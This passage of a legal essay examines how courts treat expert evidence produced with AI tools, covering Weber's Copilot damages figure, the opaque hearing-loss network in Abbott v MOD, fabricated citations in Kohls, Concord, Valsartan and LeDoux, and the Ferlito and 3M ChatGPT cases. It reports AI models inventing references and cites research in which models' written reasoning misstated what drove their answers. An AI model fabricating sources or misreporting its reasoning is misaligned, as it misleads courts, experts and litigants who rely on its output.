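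The variation at temperature zero comes partly from rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of additions can change the last digits. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results on an ordinary computer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this effect by running models at three levels of precision on 12 computing set-ups.

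A commercial service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. Thinking Machines Lab, according to the programmer Simon Willison, attributes most of the variation to changing server load. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one the program picks, and everything after it may change. When the lab switched to software that does the additions the same way regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But *GYROval* notes that commercial services do not currently guarantee this.

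Suppliers' updates can also change the answers, so *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers archive the raw outputs. An expert can do the same, since a saved answer at least shows what the tool returned at the time.

Many current tools avoid part of the problem by having the model write a short program or a spreadsheet formula, which ordinary software then runs to do the arithmetic. If the expert saves the program and the data, anyone can run it again and get the same figure. The model might still write a different program next time, perhaps one that leaves out dividends, so the expert has to read the program that produced the reported figure and check its assumptions.

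Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* describes a version of Copilot that does calculations in the user's own workbook, but Microsoft advises users not to rely on it for financial or legal decisions. A different feature let users put prompts into spreadsheet cells, and on its help page Microsoft told them to use ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reports that the company is withdrawing that feature, but the advice would have applied to Ranson's calculation.

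### Asking Copilot about itself

Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. Its answers recommended verification by experts, and from this he inferred that Copilot's developers recognised that a trained person needs to supervise it.

Goldman calls this "a bit of a parlor trick" because Copilot does not reach such answers by reasoning. He is right that they are poor evidence, since nothing suggests that Copilot tested its calculations before replying. One of its answers to Schopf began "you bet", and if Copilot's warnings count as evidence, that answer should too. Microsoft's published warnings support Schopf's inference about the developers much better. Mosby advises experts to find out whether a tool's developers consider it reliable enough for court, and experts can look for this in the documentation.

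### Disclosure and a *Frye* hearing

Schopf then stated a rule that a lawyer must disclose the use of AI before introducing evidence "generated by an artificial intelligence product or system". Under this rule, the evidence should also go through a *Frye* hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. The judge decides how extensive the hearing should be and may hold it before trial or when the lawyer offers the evidence.

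The rule has limited authority. It did not affect the result, because Schopf had already rejected Owen's objections and found Ranson's figures unreliable for other reasons, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The rule might not have covered Ranson's report either. Schopf distinguished generative AI from "assistive" materials, which a person prepares with AI's help and AI does not generate alone, and he mentioned only generated evidence in his rule. A human calculation that Copilot only checked seems closer to the assistive kind.

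He contrasted Copilot with the DNA software in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), which New York's highest court accepted. In that case, experts had explained the software's formulas and processes at a full *Frye* hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles about it. A useful hearing on Copilot would be harder to hold. The DNA software had one purpose, while people use Copilot for thousands, and acceptance for one purpose would not establish acceptance for another.

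Goldman would have preferred no special rule for AI. He argues that experts already have to explain their methods, and that someone who calculates returns in Excel should probably hand over the spreadsheet, so a reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. This seems right for Ranson, since ordinary questioning exposed the problem with his evidence. A duty to disclose is still worth having because a page of figures looks the same whether or not AI helped to produce it, and the other side may not think to ask. Disclosure also costs very little, while a *Frye* hearing on every AI-assisted calculation would often cost more than the calculation is worth, especially if the expert can repeat it in a spreadsheet.

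### A repeatable tool that still failed: Abbott v MOD

An English judge has since rejected evidence from a tool that does give the same answer every time. In *David Abbott & Ors v Ministry of Defence* (2026), Mr Justice Garnham decided issues common to more than 10,000 claims for hearing loss by former members of the armed forces. One of the diagnostic methods before him was MLP(18), a small neural network that classifies hearing tests. It is not generative AI, because it returns a single number rather than text.

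Moore and Schlittenlacher (2023), in *Diagnosing Noise-Induced Hearing Loss Sustained During Military Service Using Deep Neural Networks*, gave the network 18 inputs: a man's hearing thresholds at six frequencies in each ear, and the six thresholds expected at his age. It puts the inputs on a common scale, combines them into two weighted sums, a and b, and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.656 + 1.598 tanh(a) + 1.011 tanh(b))))

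A higher p points towards damage from military noise. The network has only 41 weights, all of which Moore and Schlittenlacher published, and it runs in Excel. When tested on people whose data they had not used in training, the network gave a positive result for 98.6% of 142 military claimants and a negative one for 90.2% of 92 people with no known exposure to intense noise.

Even so, they acknowledged that it is "difficult to interpret exactly how it works". The weights show that hearing loss at 4 and 6 kHz counts heavily, but they do not give a medical reason for one man's result.

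Garnham held that for a judge to accept a diagnosis on this basis would be "a complete dereliction of duty". Under cross-examination, Professor Moore had agreed that the output was a black box and that a surgeon using it would not know why a result was positive. A surgeon who had tried the spreadsheet told the court he had stopped using it because he could not challenge its results. Garnham added that an appeal court could not test the reasoning either. He did not rule out a method that the evidence proved "entirely reliable in every case", but concluded that MLP(18) could not yet give significant support even to a diagnosis reached on other grounds.

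He would also have rejected it because of its training data. One group was people claiming compensation, most of whom the researchers assumed had noise damage, and the other was Germans with no known exposure to intense noise. The network may therefore have learned to recognise poor hearing in general. It was also suitable only for men aged 29 to 60, although many claimants were older. In *Diagnosing Noise-Induced Hearing Loss Sustained During Military Service for Men*, Moore, von Gablenz and colleagues (2026) have since reported that it gave too many false positives in informal tests on men over 60. Running the network again on the same men would repeat those errors.

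Garnham preferred rM-NIHL, an earlier method of Moore's with explicit rules, such as looking for a dip of a certain depth in a hearing test chart. In Moore and Schlittenlacher's comparison, that method wrongly gave a positive result for 36% of the people without known exposure, compared with 10% for MLP(18). This gap may be misleading because it depends on the same doubtful groups. But Garnham was apparently willing to give up some measured accuracy for a method whose reasons the parties could dispute. For example, the Ministry of Defence can argue that a dip was there before a soldier enlisted, but it would find it hard to dispute two weighted sums in that way.

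Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the judgment contains no particular analysis of the AI point, so it may be a weak guide to how English courts will treat other opaque tools.

### What should an expert have to explain?

Mosby draws two strict lessons from *Weber*. Experts should use an AI tool only if they fully understand it and can explain how it works and how it generated the results, and they should rely only on results that are fully replicable. Read literally, the first lesson would rule out every large language model, because nobody can fully trace how billions of weights produced a particular answer. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites research by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning misrepresented what had driven their answers.

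In *Weber*, the court could have checked Ranson's damages figure using his formula, his dates and the fund's published returns, without knowing anything about Copilot. Even a perfect explanation of how Copilot works would not have helped much, because it would not have let the court check the figure.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate* sets a more useful standard for calculations. A high-stakes figure should come out the same each time, it should break down into steps, and an independent person should be able to reconstruct it from the same inputs. The paper concludes that language models are the wrong basis for such work because they need so many safeguards. That objection is much weaker if the expert uses the model to find a method and then rebuilds the calculation in a spreadsheet, because the figure no longer depends on the model.

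*Abbott* is more difficult because nobody could independently reconstruct the answer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "gold standard" for diagnosing hearing loss from military noise. When a court cannot check the result, it has to rely on the method, so it reasonably wants either reasons it can examine or strong evidence that the method works on similar people. Doctors use many laboratory instruments they could not explain in detail because others have tested the instruments on samples with known contents, but MLP(18) had no comparable test.

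Still, Garnham's exception for a method that is reliable in every case seems too narrow. Hardly any diagnostic test would qualify, and the method he preferred would not. Courts should be able to give some weight to a known error rate, measured on people like the claimant, even if nobody can explain each result.

Mosby's second lesson, on replicability, is sensible for calculations but too strict for text. A model may word a summary differently each time without the summary being wrong, and the expert can compare the version in the report with the records. Replicability alone is also not enough, since a spreadsheet with the wrong start date will return the same wrong answer every time.

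Ranson needed a worksheet that listed the start date and the reason for it, the fund's return for each year, the fees and taxes, and the money from the actual sale. Copilot could have helped him build it. If he had been able to defend each line under questioning, forgetting his prompt would have mattered much less. Looking up the start date might also have led him to the 2008 deed.

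## Invented citations: four cases with different outcomes

The faults in Ranson's damages figure took some work to find, but anyone with a library database can discover in minutes that an article does not exist. Opposing lawyers therefore look for invented references, and they have found them in the work of well-qualified experts. Between January 2025 and August 2026, four American federal courts responded differently to such references. One judge excluded a professor's whole declaration, and another struck a single paragraph. A court-appointed special master admitted an expert's opinions despite ten bad references. In the most recent case, the judge excluded the expert and dismissed the plaintiff's remaining claims.

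### How GPT-4o filled in Hancock's references

*Kohls v. Ellison* concerned a Minnesota law against using deepfakes, realistic but fake videos or recordings, to harm a political candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls, a conservative satirist, and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, opposed the request with declarations from two professors, including Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, who studies technology and misinformation. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024) reports that Hancock's 12-page declaration had 15 citations, two of which did not lead to any source. A third named the wrong authors for a real study.

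Hancock explained the errors in a second declaration, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes at length. He had outlined the document in Word and listed his main points for each section. Sometimes he pasted a list into GPT-4o and asked for a short paragraph. Two of these lists included the marker "[cite]", his reminder to add a reference later. He thought GPT-4o had treated each marker as an instruction and replaced it with an invented reference.

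He pasted the paragraphs back into Word and edited them. Normally the markers would have shown him where references were missing, but without them both paragraphs looked finished. He usually validates the references in his academic articles with software, but he did not do this for the declaration. Checking each item in the reference list would have revealed the errors even without the markers. At ten minutes each, checking 15 references would have taken two and a half hours.

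Hancock could not remember his exact prompts, so his account is partly a reconstruction. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024), the plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that ChatGPT keeps a conversation history, which would show his prompts and how much he had changed the output. They also doubted that he could have edited the text "extensively", as he claimed, without noticing articles he had never heard of.

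Hancock offered real articles to replace the invented ones, including one he had co-written. The plaintiffs objected that the co-written article did not support his claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. According to the passages they quoted, people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and the impact of deepfakes only has "the potential to be greater". If Hancock reconstructed his prompt correctly, the stronger claim was already in the notes he gave GPT-4o, so this overstatement was probably his own.

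### Why the judge excluded all of it

Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave her reasons in the January 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. She believed Hancock's explanation and did not fault him for using AI for research. But he had signed, under penalty of perjury, a document with fake citations, and had checked it less carefully than he would check an academic article. In her view, this "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if his points were correct.

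She considered each expert's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility" instead of applying Rule 702 in full, because courts relax the rules of evidence when they decide a preliminary injunction quickly and on incomplete evidence. In this case, the relaxed rules made Hancock's credibility more important. She admitted the declaration of the other professor, Jevin West, under the same test.

Provinzino could have struck the two paragraphs with invented references and kept the rest. She went further mostly because of the oath and the time that false citations waste. These are good reasons to penalise an expert, but they have little bearing on whether the other paragraphs were reliable.

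The exclusion did the state little harm. West's declaration addressed similar topics, and Brewster notes in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* that Provinzino denied the injunction anyway. An online tracker, Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, lists the decision as affirmed on appeal in February 2026. The appeal probably adds little about how courts judge expert evidence, because the plaintiffs had no reason to challenge an exclusion they had requested.

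### A real article under the wrong title

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the error came from the expert's lawyers. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over song lyrics and wanted a sample of users' prompts and Claude's answers. Anthropic's expert, Ms Chen, proposed a 25% margin of error for the sample, while the publishers wanted 5%.

The usual formula for the sample size is

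n = z²(1 − p) / (ε²p)

where p is the expected share of relevant records, z depends on the confidence level, and ε is the margin of error as a fraction of p. Both sides accepted a p of 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000, and a z of 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Under this formula, a 25% margin requires about 1 million records and a 5% margin about 25.6 million.

An associate at Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, found an article to support Chen's margin, and a colleague, Ivana Dukanovic, had Claude format the citation. According to *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the lawyers opened the link and confirmed that the article supported Chen's point. They corrected the citation's volume and page numbers but missed the false title and authors. They also missed smaller errors in two other citations, such as "Lower Windward Environmental" for "Windward Environmental".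 Dukanovic also stated that Chen had read the real article before her declaration was filed and had based the 25% on her own knowledge.

The publishers asked the court to strike the whole declaration, as Provinzino had done with Hancock's. They objected in *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Concord Music Group, 2025) that Chen herself had not explained how she prepared it. They also argued that the real article did not support her, because Anthropic had called 25% "widely accepted" while the article recommends anything from 10% to 50%. The article seems to support 25% as a reasonable choice, but not as a settled standard.

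In *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She distinguished *Kohls* because the article existed and a person had found it, so she struck only the paragraph that cited it.

She was more worried about the manual check, because she could not see how a person could miss a completely different title. Dukanovic's account suggests that the lawyers missed it because they were checking whether the article supported the claim, which they could do by reading it, without comparing its title with the one in the footnote.

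Losing the paragraph did limited damage because both experts had answered questions at the hearing. Chen accepted margins of error from 10% to 50%, and the publishers' expert accepted 5% to 25%. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, which gives a sample of 5 million records, roughly five times what Chen's margin required. Van Keulen said the harm to the declaration's credibility was a factor in her conclusion, but didn't say how much it mattered.

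### Ten bad references and a disputed deposition

The *Valsartan* litigation in New Jersey is a large group of lawsuits over blood pressure drugs that contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. Dr Sawyer, an expert for one plaintiff, gave an opinion on whether the contamination had caused harm. In May 2025, defence lawyers questioned him about his references at a deposition, where a witness answers under oath before trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* quotes both sides' accounts of what happened.

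According to the plaintiff, Sawyer "forthrightly explained" that he had used an AI tool to find scientific literature. He had cited ten references incorrectly, mostly in a two-page background section on NDMA. Some of the sources existed, such as a government announcement cited with a broken link and studies cited with scrambled author names. The plaintiff argued that none of the ten affected the method Sawyer used to reach his opinion.

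The defence said that Sawyer had first testified, falsely, that the invented articles were real and that he had reviewed them. One was cited as "Yuan 2027", which is two years after the deposition, though the year may be a typing error in the defence's brief. He admitted that the citations were false only after repeated questions, and neither he nor the plaintiff's lawyers ever identified the tool. He had also testified that he took wording for parts of the report directly from these sources, so the defence argued that they were part of the basis for his opinion on causation.

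If the defence was right, Sawyer's conduct was much worse than Hancock's, because Hancock overlooked two references, whereas Sawyer told the lawyers under oath that he had read articles that did not exist. The testimony about wording is also hard to reconcile with the plaintiff's account. Nobody can copy from an article that does not exist, so the words probably came from the AI tool.

The special master, retired appeals judge Thomas Vanaskie, admitted Sawyer's opinions in September 2025. He found that they came from reliable scientific methods and had "good grounds". He held that the failure to verify the references might justify awarding costs to the defence, and that the defence could cross-examine Sawyer about it at trial. The passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy does not mention the allegedly false testimony. This seems a serious gap, because an expert's willingness to vouch for unread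 sources also bears on whether a court can trust the expert's account of the method.

The defendants appealed to Judge Renée Bumb, but she granted them summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and treated the appeal as moot. As a result, no higher judge has decided whether Vanaskie was right. The defendants can raise the objection again if Sawyer testifies in another of the lawsuits.

### The same errors in two reports

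Joann LeDoux, an Army nurse, sued the makers and sellers of supplements meant to improve cognition. She claimed that the supplements contained amphetamines, which made her fail a military drug test and led to a court-martial that ended her career (Kim, 2026, *AI Hallucinations in Court*).

In an *Order to Show Cause* issued in February 2026, Judge Tiffany Cartwright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington listed false quotations, cases and references from at least five filings by LeDoux's lawyer. Some were in the expert reports. One expert, James Kababick, had cited a real article on distinguishing similar drug molecules, but with the wrong author, journal and year and a partly wrong title. Claude had garbled Chen's citation in much the same way.

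A second expert, Ronald Shippee, had cited the same articles with the same errors. Cartwright thought this suggested the lawyer had been involved enough in the drafting to "jeopardize the experts' independence".

The lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI at first, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). She eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools had generated the false citations. One brief had claimed, partly through an invented quotation, that supplements are "uniquely prone" to adulteration and degradation. Her correction replaced this claim with a genuine quotation from Kababick, but it made a different point, that amphetamines are known to degrade over time. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that in July Cartwright imposed a $3,000 sanction and ordered the lawyer to certify in every later filing in the case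 that she had independently verified all the citations.

The defence had meanwhile asked for summary judgment, and LeDoux's lawyer responded with an expert report. On August 18, 2026, Cartwright excluded the expert under Rule 702 because of multiple hallucinated citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* reports that she repeated Provinzino's phrase about shattered credibility. Without the expert, LeDoux did not have enough evidence to go to trial. Cartwright dismissed the claims with prejudice, so LeDoux cannot bring them again.

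The false citations were only part of why the case failed. Cartwright had already dismissed the claims about amphetamines, and in January she had excluded other experts on procedural grounds. The August ruling ended what remained, and LeDoux lost far more than her lawyer's $3,000. Brewster notes that clients like her may be able to sue their lawyers for malpractice, but they would have to prove that the mistake caused the loss.

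### What explains the different outcomes?

The four cases differ in several ways at once:

| Case | False references | Response to the challenge | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls* | Two invented articles, one with wrong authors | Hancock admitted the errors and explained them within 12 days | Preliminary injunction | Whole declaration excluded |
| *Concord* | One real article with a false title and authors, small errors in two others | The lawyers admitted the errors and explained them within two days | Dispute over disclosure | One paragraph struck |
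| *Valsartan* | Ten, some invented and some garbled | Sawyer vouched for the articles before admitting the errors, according to the defence | Before a possible jury trial | Opinions admitted |
| *LeDoux* | Multiple hallucinated citations | The lawyer denied using AI and later conceded it | Summary judgment | Expert excluded, claims dismissed |

Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, suggest that courts punish larger errors more severely. That fits *Kohls*, where Hancock cited articles that did not exist, and *Concord*, where Chen's citation linked to a real article. It does not fit *Valsartan*, where the court did not exclude Sawyer's opinions even though he had ten bad references and Hancock had three.

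Vanaskie focused more on whether Sawyer's opinion depended on the references. Had Provinzino taken the same approach, Hancock would probably have lost at most two paragraphs of his declaration. He could name real research for both points, although the plaintiffs disputed how well his own article supported one of them. But Provinzino held that the accuracy of his points could not save the declaration.

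Candour did not save the evidence either. Provinzino commended Hancock and Ellison for their prompt admissions but still excluded the declaration. Sawyer's evidence was not excluded, even though Sawyer allegedly defended invented articles under oath. Candour may have more effect on whether a judge punishes the people involved. Provinzino sanctioned nobody, but Cartwright imposed a fine after describing the corrections by LeDoux's lawyer as "incomplete at best and misleading at worst".

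Provinzino put great weight on the oath, but Chen's declaration was also sworn, and the court struck only one paragraph of it. Sawyer was also under oath when he discussed his references.

The stage of the case probably explains more. Provinzino had to decide the injunction herself, and nobody had cross-examined Hancock, so she had little to rely on except what he had written. Van Keulen could question Chen at the hearing and, much as in *Celsius*, use the answers even though the document was defective. Vanaskie could expect a jury to hear Sawyer cross-examined about his references.

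On this view, the wording of the *LeDoux* decision is awkward, because a judge considering summary judgment must generally leave witnesses' credibility to the jury. Provinzino was deciding the facts herself, so she could say that Hancock had lost her trust. Cartwright could still exclude the opinion as unreliable, and multiple invented sources may well justify that. The lawyer's part in writing the reports seems a stronger reason for exclusion than the expert's damaged credibility, because it raises doubts about whose opinions the reports contained.

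Four decisions are too few to tell these explanations apart, and none of the judges had to follow the others' rulings. A different judge might have treated Hancock as leniently as van Keulen treated Chen.

### Do false citations reveal who did the reasoning?

An expert can reasonably object that a false citation proves only carelessness. Hancock says he wrote down his points before GPT-4o turned them into paragraphs. If so, the invented references show that he did not check two footnotes, but the argument could still have been his own.

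Hancock's own account gave a better reason to ask how much of the thinking was his. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (2024) quotes a statement in which he said he used tools like GPT-4o for "search, analysis, formatting and drafting". He also wrote that he was already familiar with "many" of the articles GPT-4o summarised, and the plaintiffs inferred that he had not read the others. If they were right, part of his opinion had the same problem as Faraj's report, and correct references would not have solved it.

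A clean reference list is also weak evidence that an expert did the reasoning. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, asked eight generations of free ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a document with 15 citations would have no invented ones about 36% of the time. At a rate of 1%, which a newer model with a good search tool might achieve, about 86% of such documents would have none. As models improve, more experts will be able to submit an AI-written report with no invented citations to reveal how it was written.

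Some errors do reveal who wrote the text. Two specialists are very unlikely to misattribute the same articles in the same way unless they share a source, and in *LeDoux* the source was the lawyer. Sawyer testified that he took wording from articles that did not exist, which suggests that AI wrote parts of his report. In *Kohls*, however, the errors were consistent with both Hancock's account and a much larger role for GPT-4o.

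A court that wants to know who did the reasoning should therefore ask the expert to defend the paragraph without the citation, as well as look at the notes and prompts. This takes time, and a judge deciding an urgent injunction may prefer to exclude a careless declaration, which is defensible because the side calling the expert must show that the evidence is reliable. But Provinzino also warned about experts who "abdicate their independent judgment", and two unchecked references do not show that Hancock did so. Van Keulen was right not to apply those words to Chen.

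### How to check a citation

Liu and colleagues sort false legal citations into five types. The case may not exist, or the reference may lead to a different case from the one named. The page number may be wrong, the quotation may be inaccurate, or a real case may not support the claim. References to scientific articles go wrong in similar ways, so a full check has several steps:

1. Find the article in a library database or on the journal's website, without using the tool that produced the citation.
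2. Compare the authors, title, journal, year and page numbers with the published version.
3. Find the relevant passage and compare any quotation word for word.
4. Read enough of the article to decide whether it supports the claim, and how strongly.

Hancock's two invented articles would have failed at the first step. The Latham lawyers did most of these checks for Chen's article but did not compare the title and authors. An assistant can do the first three steps, but the expert should do the last because it often takes specialist knowledge to see that a study measured something slightly different or reached a weaker conclusion.

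The check should also come after all formatting and editing. Dukanovic traced all the errors in Chen's footnotes to the formatting, so a lawyer who had checked the original sources before that step would not have found them.

AI can help with some of this. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web and tested it on excerpts from briefs with deliberate errors. It caught every non-existent case and 97.1% of the mismatched names, but only 82.6% of the misquotations and 84.0% of the misrepresented cases. It found 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Newer models may do better, but at those rates an expert who relied on the tool would miss about one in six misquotations and misrepresented cases, the errors that most affect the substance of an opinion.

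Brewster warns that asking generative AI to check AI-written testimony may be circular. The objection is much weaker if the tool only finds the published article and a person then opens it.

### Counsel's duty to ask

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before they file a document. In *Kohls*, Provinzino suggested that this "may now require" lawyers to ask witnesses whether they used AI to draft their declarations and what they did to verify the output. Provinzino accepted that Ellison's office had not known about the false citations, but she reminded its lawyers that they could not delegate their responsibility for what they filed.

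This was a suggestion, and she did not find that Ellison's lawyers had broken the rule. Rule 11 also excludes disclosures exchanged under Rule 26, so it does not cover an expert report until someone files it with the court. Lawyers still have good reasons to ask earlier. Brewster cites their professional duties of competence and diligence, and their duty to correct evidence they discover is false. Courts have traditionally let lawyers rely on an expert's opinion without much checking, but Brewster argues that generative AI may have changed this. He thinks lawyers should check every citation as well as ask about AI.

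Lawyers who do not ask whether their expert used AI may not find out until the deposition. Dyer and colleagues describe *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah case about medical billing in which the plaintiffs learned at their expert's deposition that he had used ChatGPT. His report was apparently full of misquotations and false citations. The plaintiffs asked to replace him, and the defendants asked the court to exclude him and award costs. The court paused the case and then dismissed it in September 2025, without objection from either side, before ruling on either request.

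Opponents are also likely to check citations. Kim, who writes from the defence side, advises lawyers to examine every citation in the other side's briefs and give the judge a table of the errors, as the defence did in *LeDoux*. Mealey's (2026) reports that parties in a South Carolina pollution case were arguing in July over whether an industrial hygienist's use of AI had produced fake citations.

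"Did you use AI?" is too vague, because some experts will not think of a search summary or a formatted footnote as AI use. The lawyer would do better to ask which tools the expert used, for which parts of the report, whether the prompts still exist, and who compared each output with its source. The lawyer or an assistant should then open the sources, because the expert's word may not be enough. Sawyer allegedly vouched for articles that did not exist.

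Experts should question their lawyers too. In *Concord* and *LeDoux*, lawyers used the AI tools that produced the false citations in documents bearing the experts' names. Before signing, an expert should find out what the lawyers have added or reformatted since the last draft and check those changes. Brewster suggests that lawyers put terms on AI use into their contracts with experts. Those contracts could also require lawyers to tell the expert whenever they use AI on the report.

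## AI used after the opinion and AI used to reach it: Ferlito and the 3M explosion trial

An expert can check every citation in a report and still have taken the opinion from a chatbot, so opposing lawyers also ask when the expert first used the tool. Two American experts said they had formed their opinions before using ChatGPT. Mark Lehnert had already written his report, and a federal judge in New York accepted his account. Josh Autenrieth, an expert hired by 3M for its defense over a fatal explosion in Houston, had ChatGPT draft his report, and he stated the conclusion he needed in his first prompt.

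### The splitting maul

In 2017, Joseph Ferlito bought a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting logs, from Harbor Freight Tools. Several months later, the head came off as he was hanging the maul up, injuring his nose and left eye. He sued the company for defective design. Harbor Freight blamed misuse and pointed to a large crack in the handle.

Lehnert, Ferlito's expert, has no engineering degree, but he holds over a dozen patents and has long experience designing and manufacturing power tools. He thought the adhesive held the maul's head too weakly, and that the maker should have put an aluminium pin through the head and handle. He did not test this design and relied on no articles, but he named other mauls on sale that have such a pin. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT about the best way to secure a hammer head to a handle, and its answer was consistent with his opinion.

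In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc* (2025), Harbor Freight argued that Lehnert's ChatGPT query and the lack of articles both made his opinion unreliable. Judge Gary Brown heard Lehnert testify in February and refused in April to exclude him. Brown saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired Lehnert's judgment, because Lehnert had used it only to confirm findings that came from decades of joining dissimilar materials. Nothing suggested that Lehnert had used it to produce false references. Brown took his test from *Kohls*, where the judge had warned about experts who replace their own judgment with ready-made AI answers.

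### Did the judge take Lehnert's word for it?

Brown's finding on ChatGPT rests on what Lehnert said at the hearing. On reliance, Brown quoted a single exchange, in which Ferlito's own lawyer suggested that Lehnert had not relied on ChatGPT and Lehnert replied "Correct". This is weak evidence because the lawyer put the answer in the question. In the same opinion, Brown criticised Lehnert for exaggerating. Lehnert had called himself an engineer, and he had implied that Harbor Freight broke an international standard before indicating that no such standard existed. Brown told Ferlito's lawyer to prepare Lehnert to avoid overstatement in front of the jury.

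A judge with these doubts arguably should have asked for the saved conversation, which would have shown the exact query and its date. The rest of the account history would have shown whether Lehnert had discussed mauls with ChatGPT before he wrote the report. Brown does not mention seeing either record.

The objection is weaker than it looks because nobody disputed the timing. Harbor Freight itself argued, in Brown's summary, that Lehnert had queried ChatGPT after completing the report. The opinion also had support that did not depend on Lehnert's honesty. Courts in that part of the country do not require an expert to test an alternative design if products on the market already use it, and anyone could look up the mauls he had named. Those mauls would exist even if ChatGPT had given him the idea of a pin. Asking for the chat history would have taken little effort, but it probably would not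 have changed the ruling.

### Does ChatGPT's agreement add any support?

Lehnert told the court that he was "quite amazed" when ChatGPT confirmed his opinion. Brown found only that the query did no harm. He did not count the confirmation in Lehnert's favour, and he did not decide whether it should impress a jury.

How much an agreement is worth depends on how often the chatbot would also agree with a wrong opinion. In the usual formula for updating a probability,

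odds after = odds before × P(agrees if right) / P(agrees if wrong)

The wording of an expert's query can largely determine how much ChatGPT's agreement supports his opinion. Suppose there is a 70% chance, before anyone asks ChatGPT, that a pin is the safer design, and that ChatGPT would recommend a pin 80% of the time if that were right and 40% of the time if it were wrong, since pins are a common way to fasten things. Its agreement then raises the probability to 82%. If the expert first tells ChatGPT that he has recommended a pin, and it agrees 95% of the time when he is right and 90% when he is wrong, the probability rises only to 71%. These rates are made up, and nobody seems to have measured them for tool handles.

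As Brown describes it, Lehnert asked the better kind of question, a general one that did not mention his opinion. Even so, some of the support may be double counted. If ChatGPT recommended a pin because its training text described tools with pins, its answer is much the same evidence as the mauls Lehnert had already named. He also asked about a hammer rather than a maul. The parties disputed whether this maul's head came off because the adhesive was weak or because Ferlito had misused the tool, and ChatGPT's answer could not help with that question.

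The query was a real test of Lehnert's opinion only if he would have reconsidered, or at least reported the disagreement, had ChatGPT disagreed. If he would have ignored the answer or reworded the question until he got a better one, ChatGPT's agreement is almost no evidence that he was right. A more useful query would have asked for engineering handbooks or test results on how tool heads fail, which Lehnert could then have read and cited. Citing them would also have answered Harbor Freight's complaint about the missing articles.

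In *Weber*, the New York trust case, Ranson also used a chatbot to check his work, and the judge refused to credit his figures. The main difference is that Ranson could not defend his damages estimate even leaving Copilot aside, whereas Lehnert could explain his pin without mentioning ChatGPT.

### The "Citation Overlay"

On the night of January 23, 2020, propylene gas leaked into Watson Grinding and Manufacturing, a Houston plant that coated metal parts. When an employee switched on a light at 4:24 the next morning, the gas exploded, killing three people and damaging or destroying hundreds of homes. 3M had serviced the plant's gas detection system, which gave no warning. More than 2,600 people sued, and Texas courts have been trying their claims against 3M in groups (Casady, 2026, *Fourth Bellwether Trial in Watson Grinding Explosion MDL Against 3M Begins*). The fourth trial opened on July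 14, 2026.

3M had hired Autenrieth only weeks earlier to say whether its technicians had met the standard of care, the level of care and skill that a competent technician would have shown. He had never been an expert witness before. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* calls him Jason, but most other coverage calls him Josh, including BIC Magazine's *KnightHawk Engineering welcomes Josh Autenrieth*, a notice of his appointment at the firm he works for.

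Mondaq calls the case *Laake v. 3M Company*, while Shargel (2026), in *Expert Witness's ChatGPT Use Highlights New AI Risks*, uses *Montenegro Enterprises v. 3M Co.* for the litigation as a whole. *Laake* is probably the right name for this trial, because Mondaq's case number matches the one Casady reported from the courtroom.

The day before Autenrieth's deposition, the plaintiffs' lawyers received about 14,000 pages of documents, including a five-page "Citation Overlay" that listed the sources for his draft report. One of the lawyers, Will Moye, recognised the list as the work of AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck report that Moye found it in a "quick scan" and mentioned using Claude, so Claude may have helped to expose Autenrieth's use of AI. At the deposition, a lawyer asked Autenrieth whether he realised that his chat was still public online. He answered "I have no idea how it works", according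 to Blaze Media's *'Expert witness' humiliated in $61 million lawsuit* (2026).

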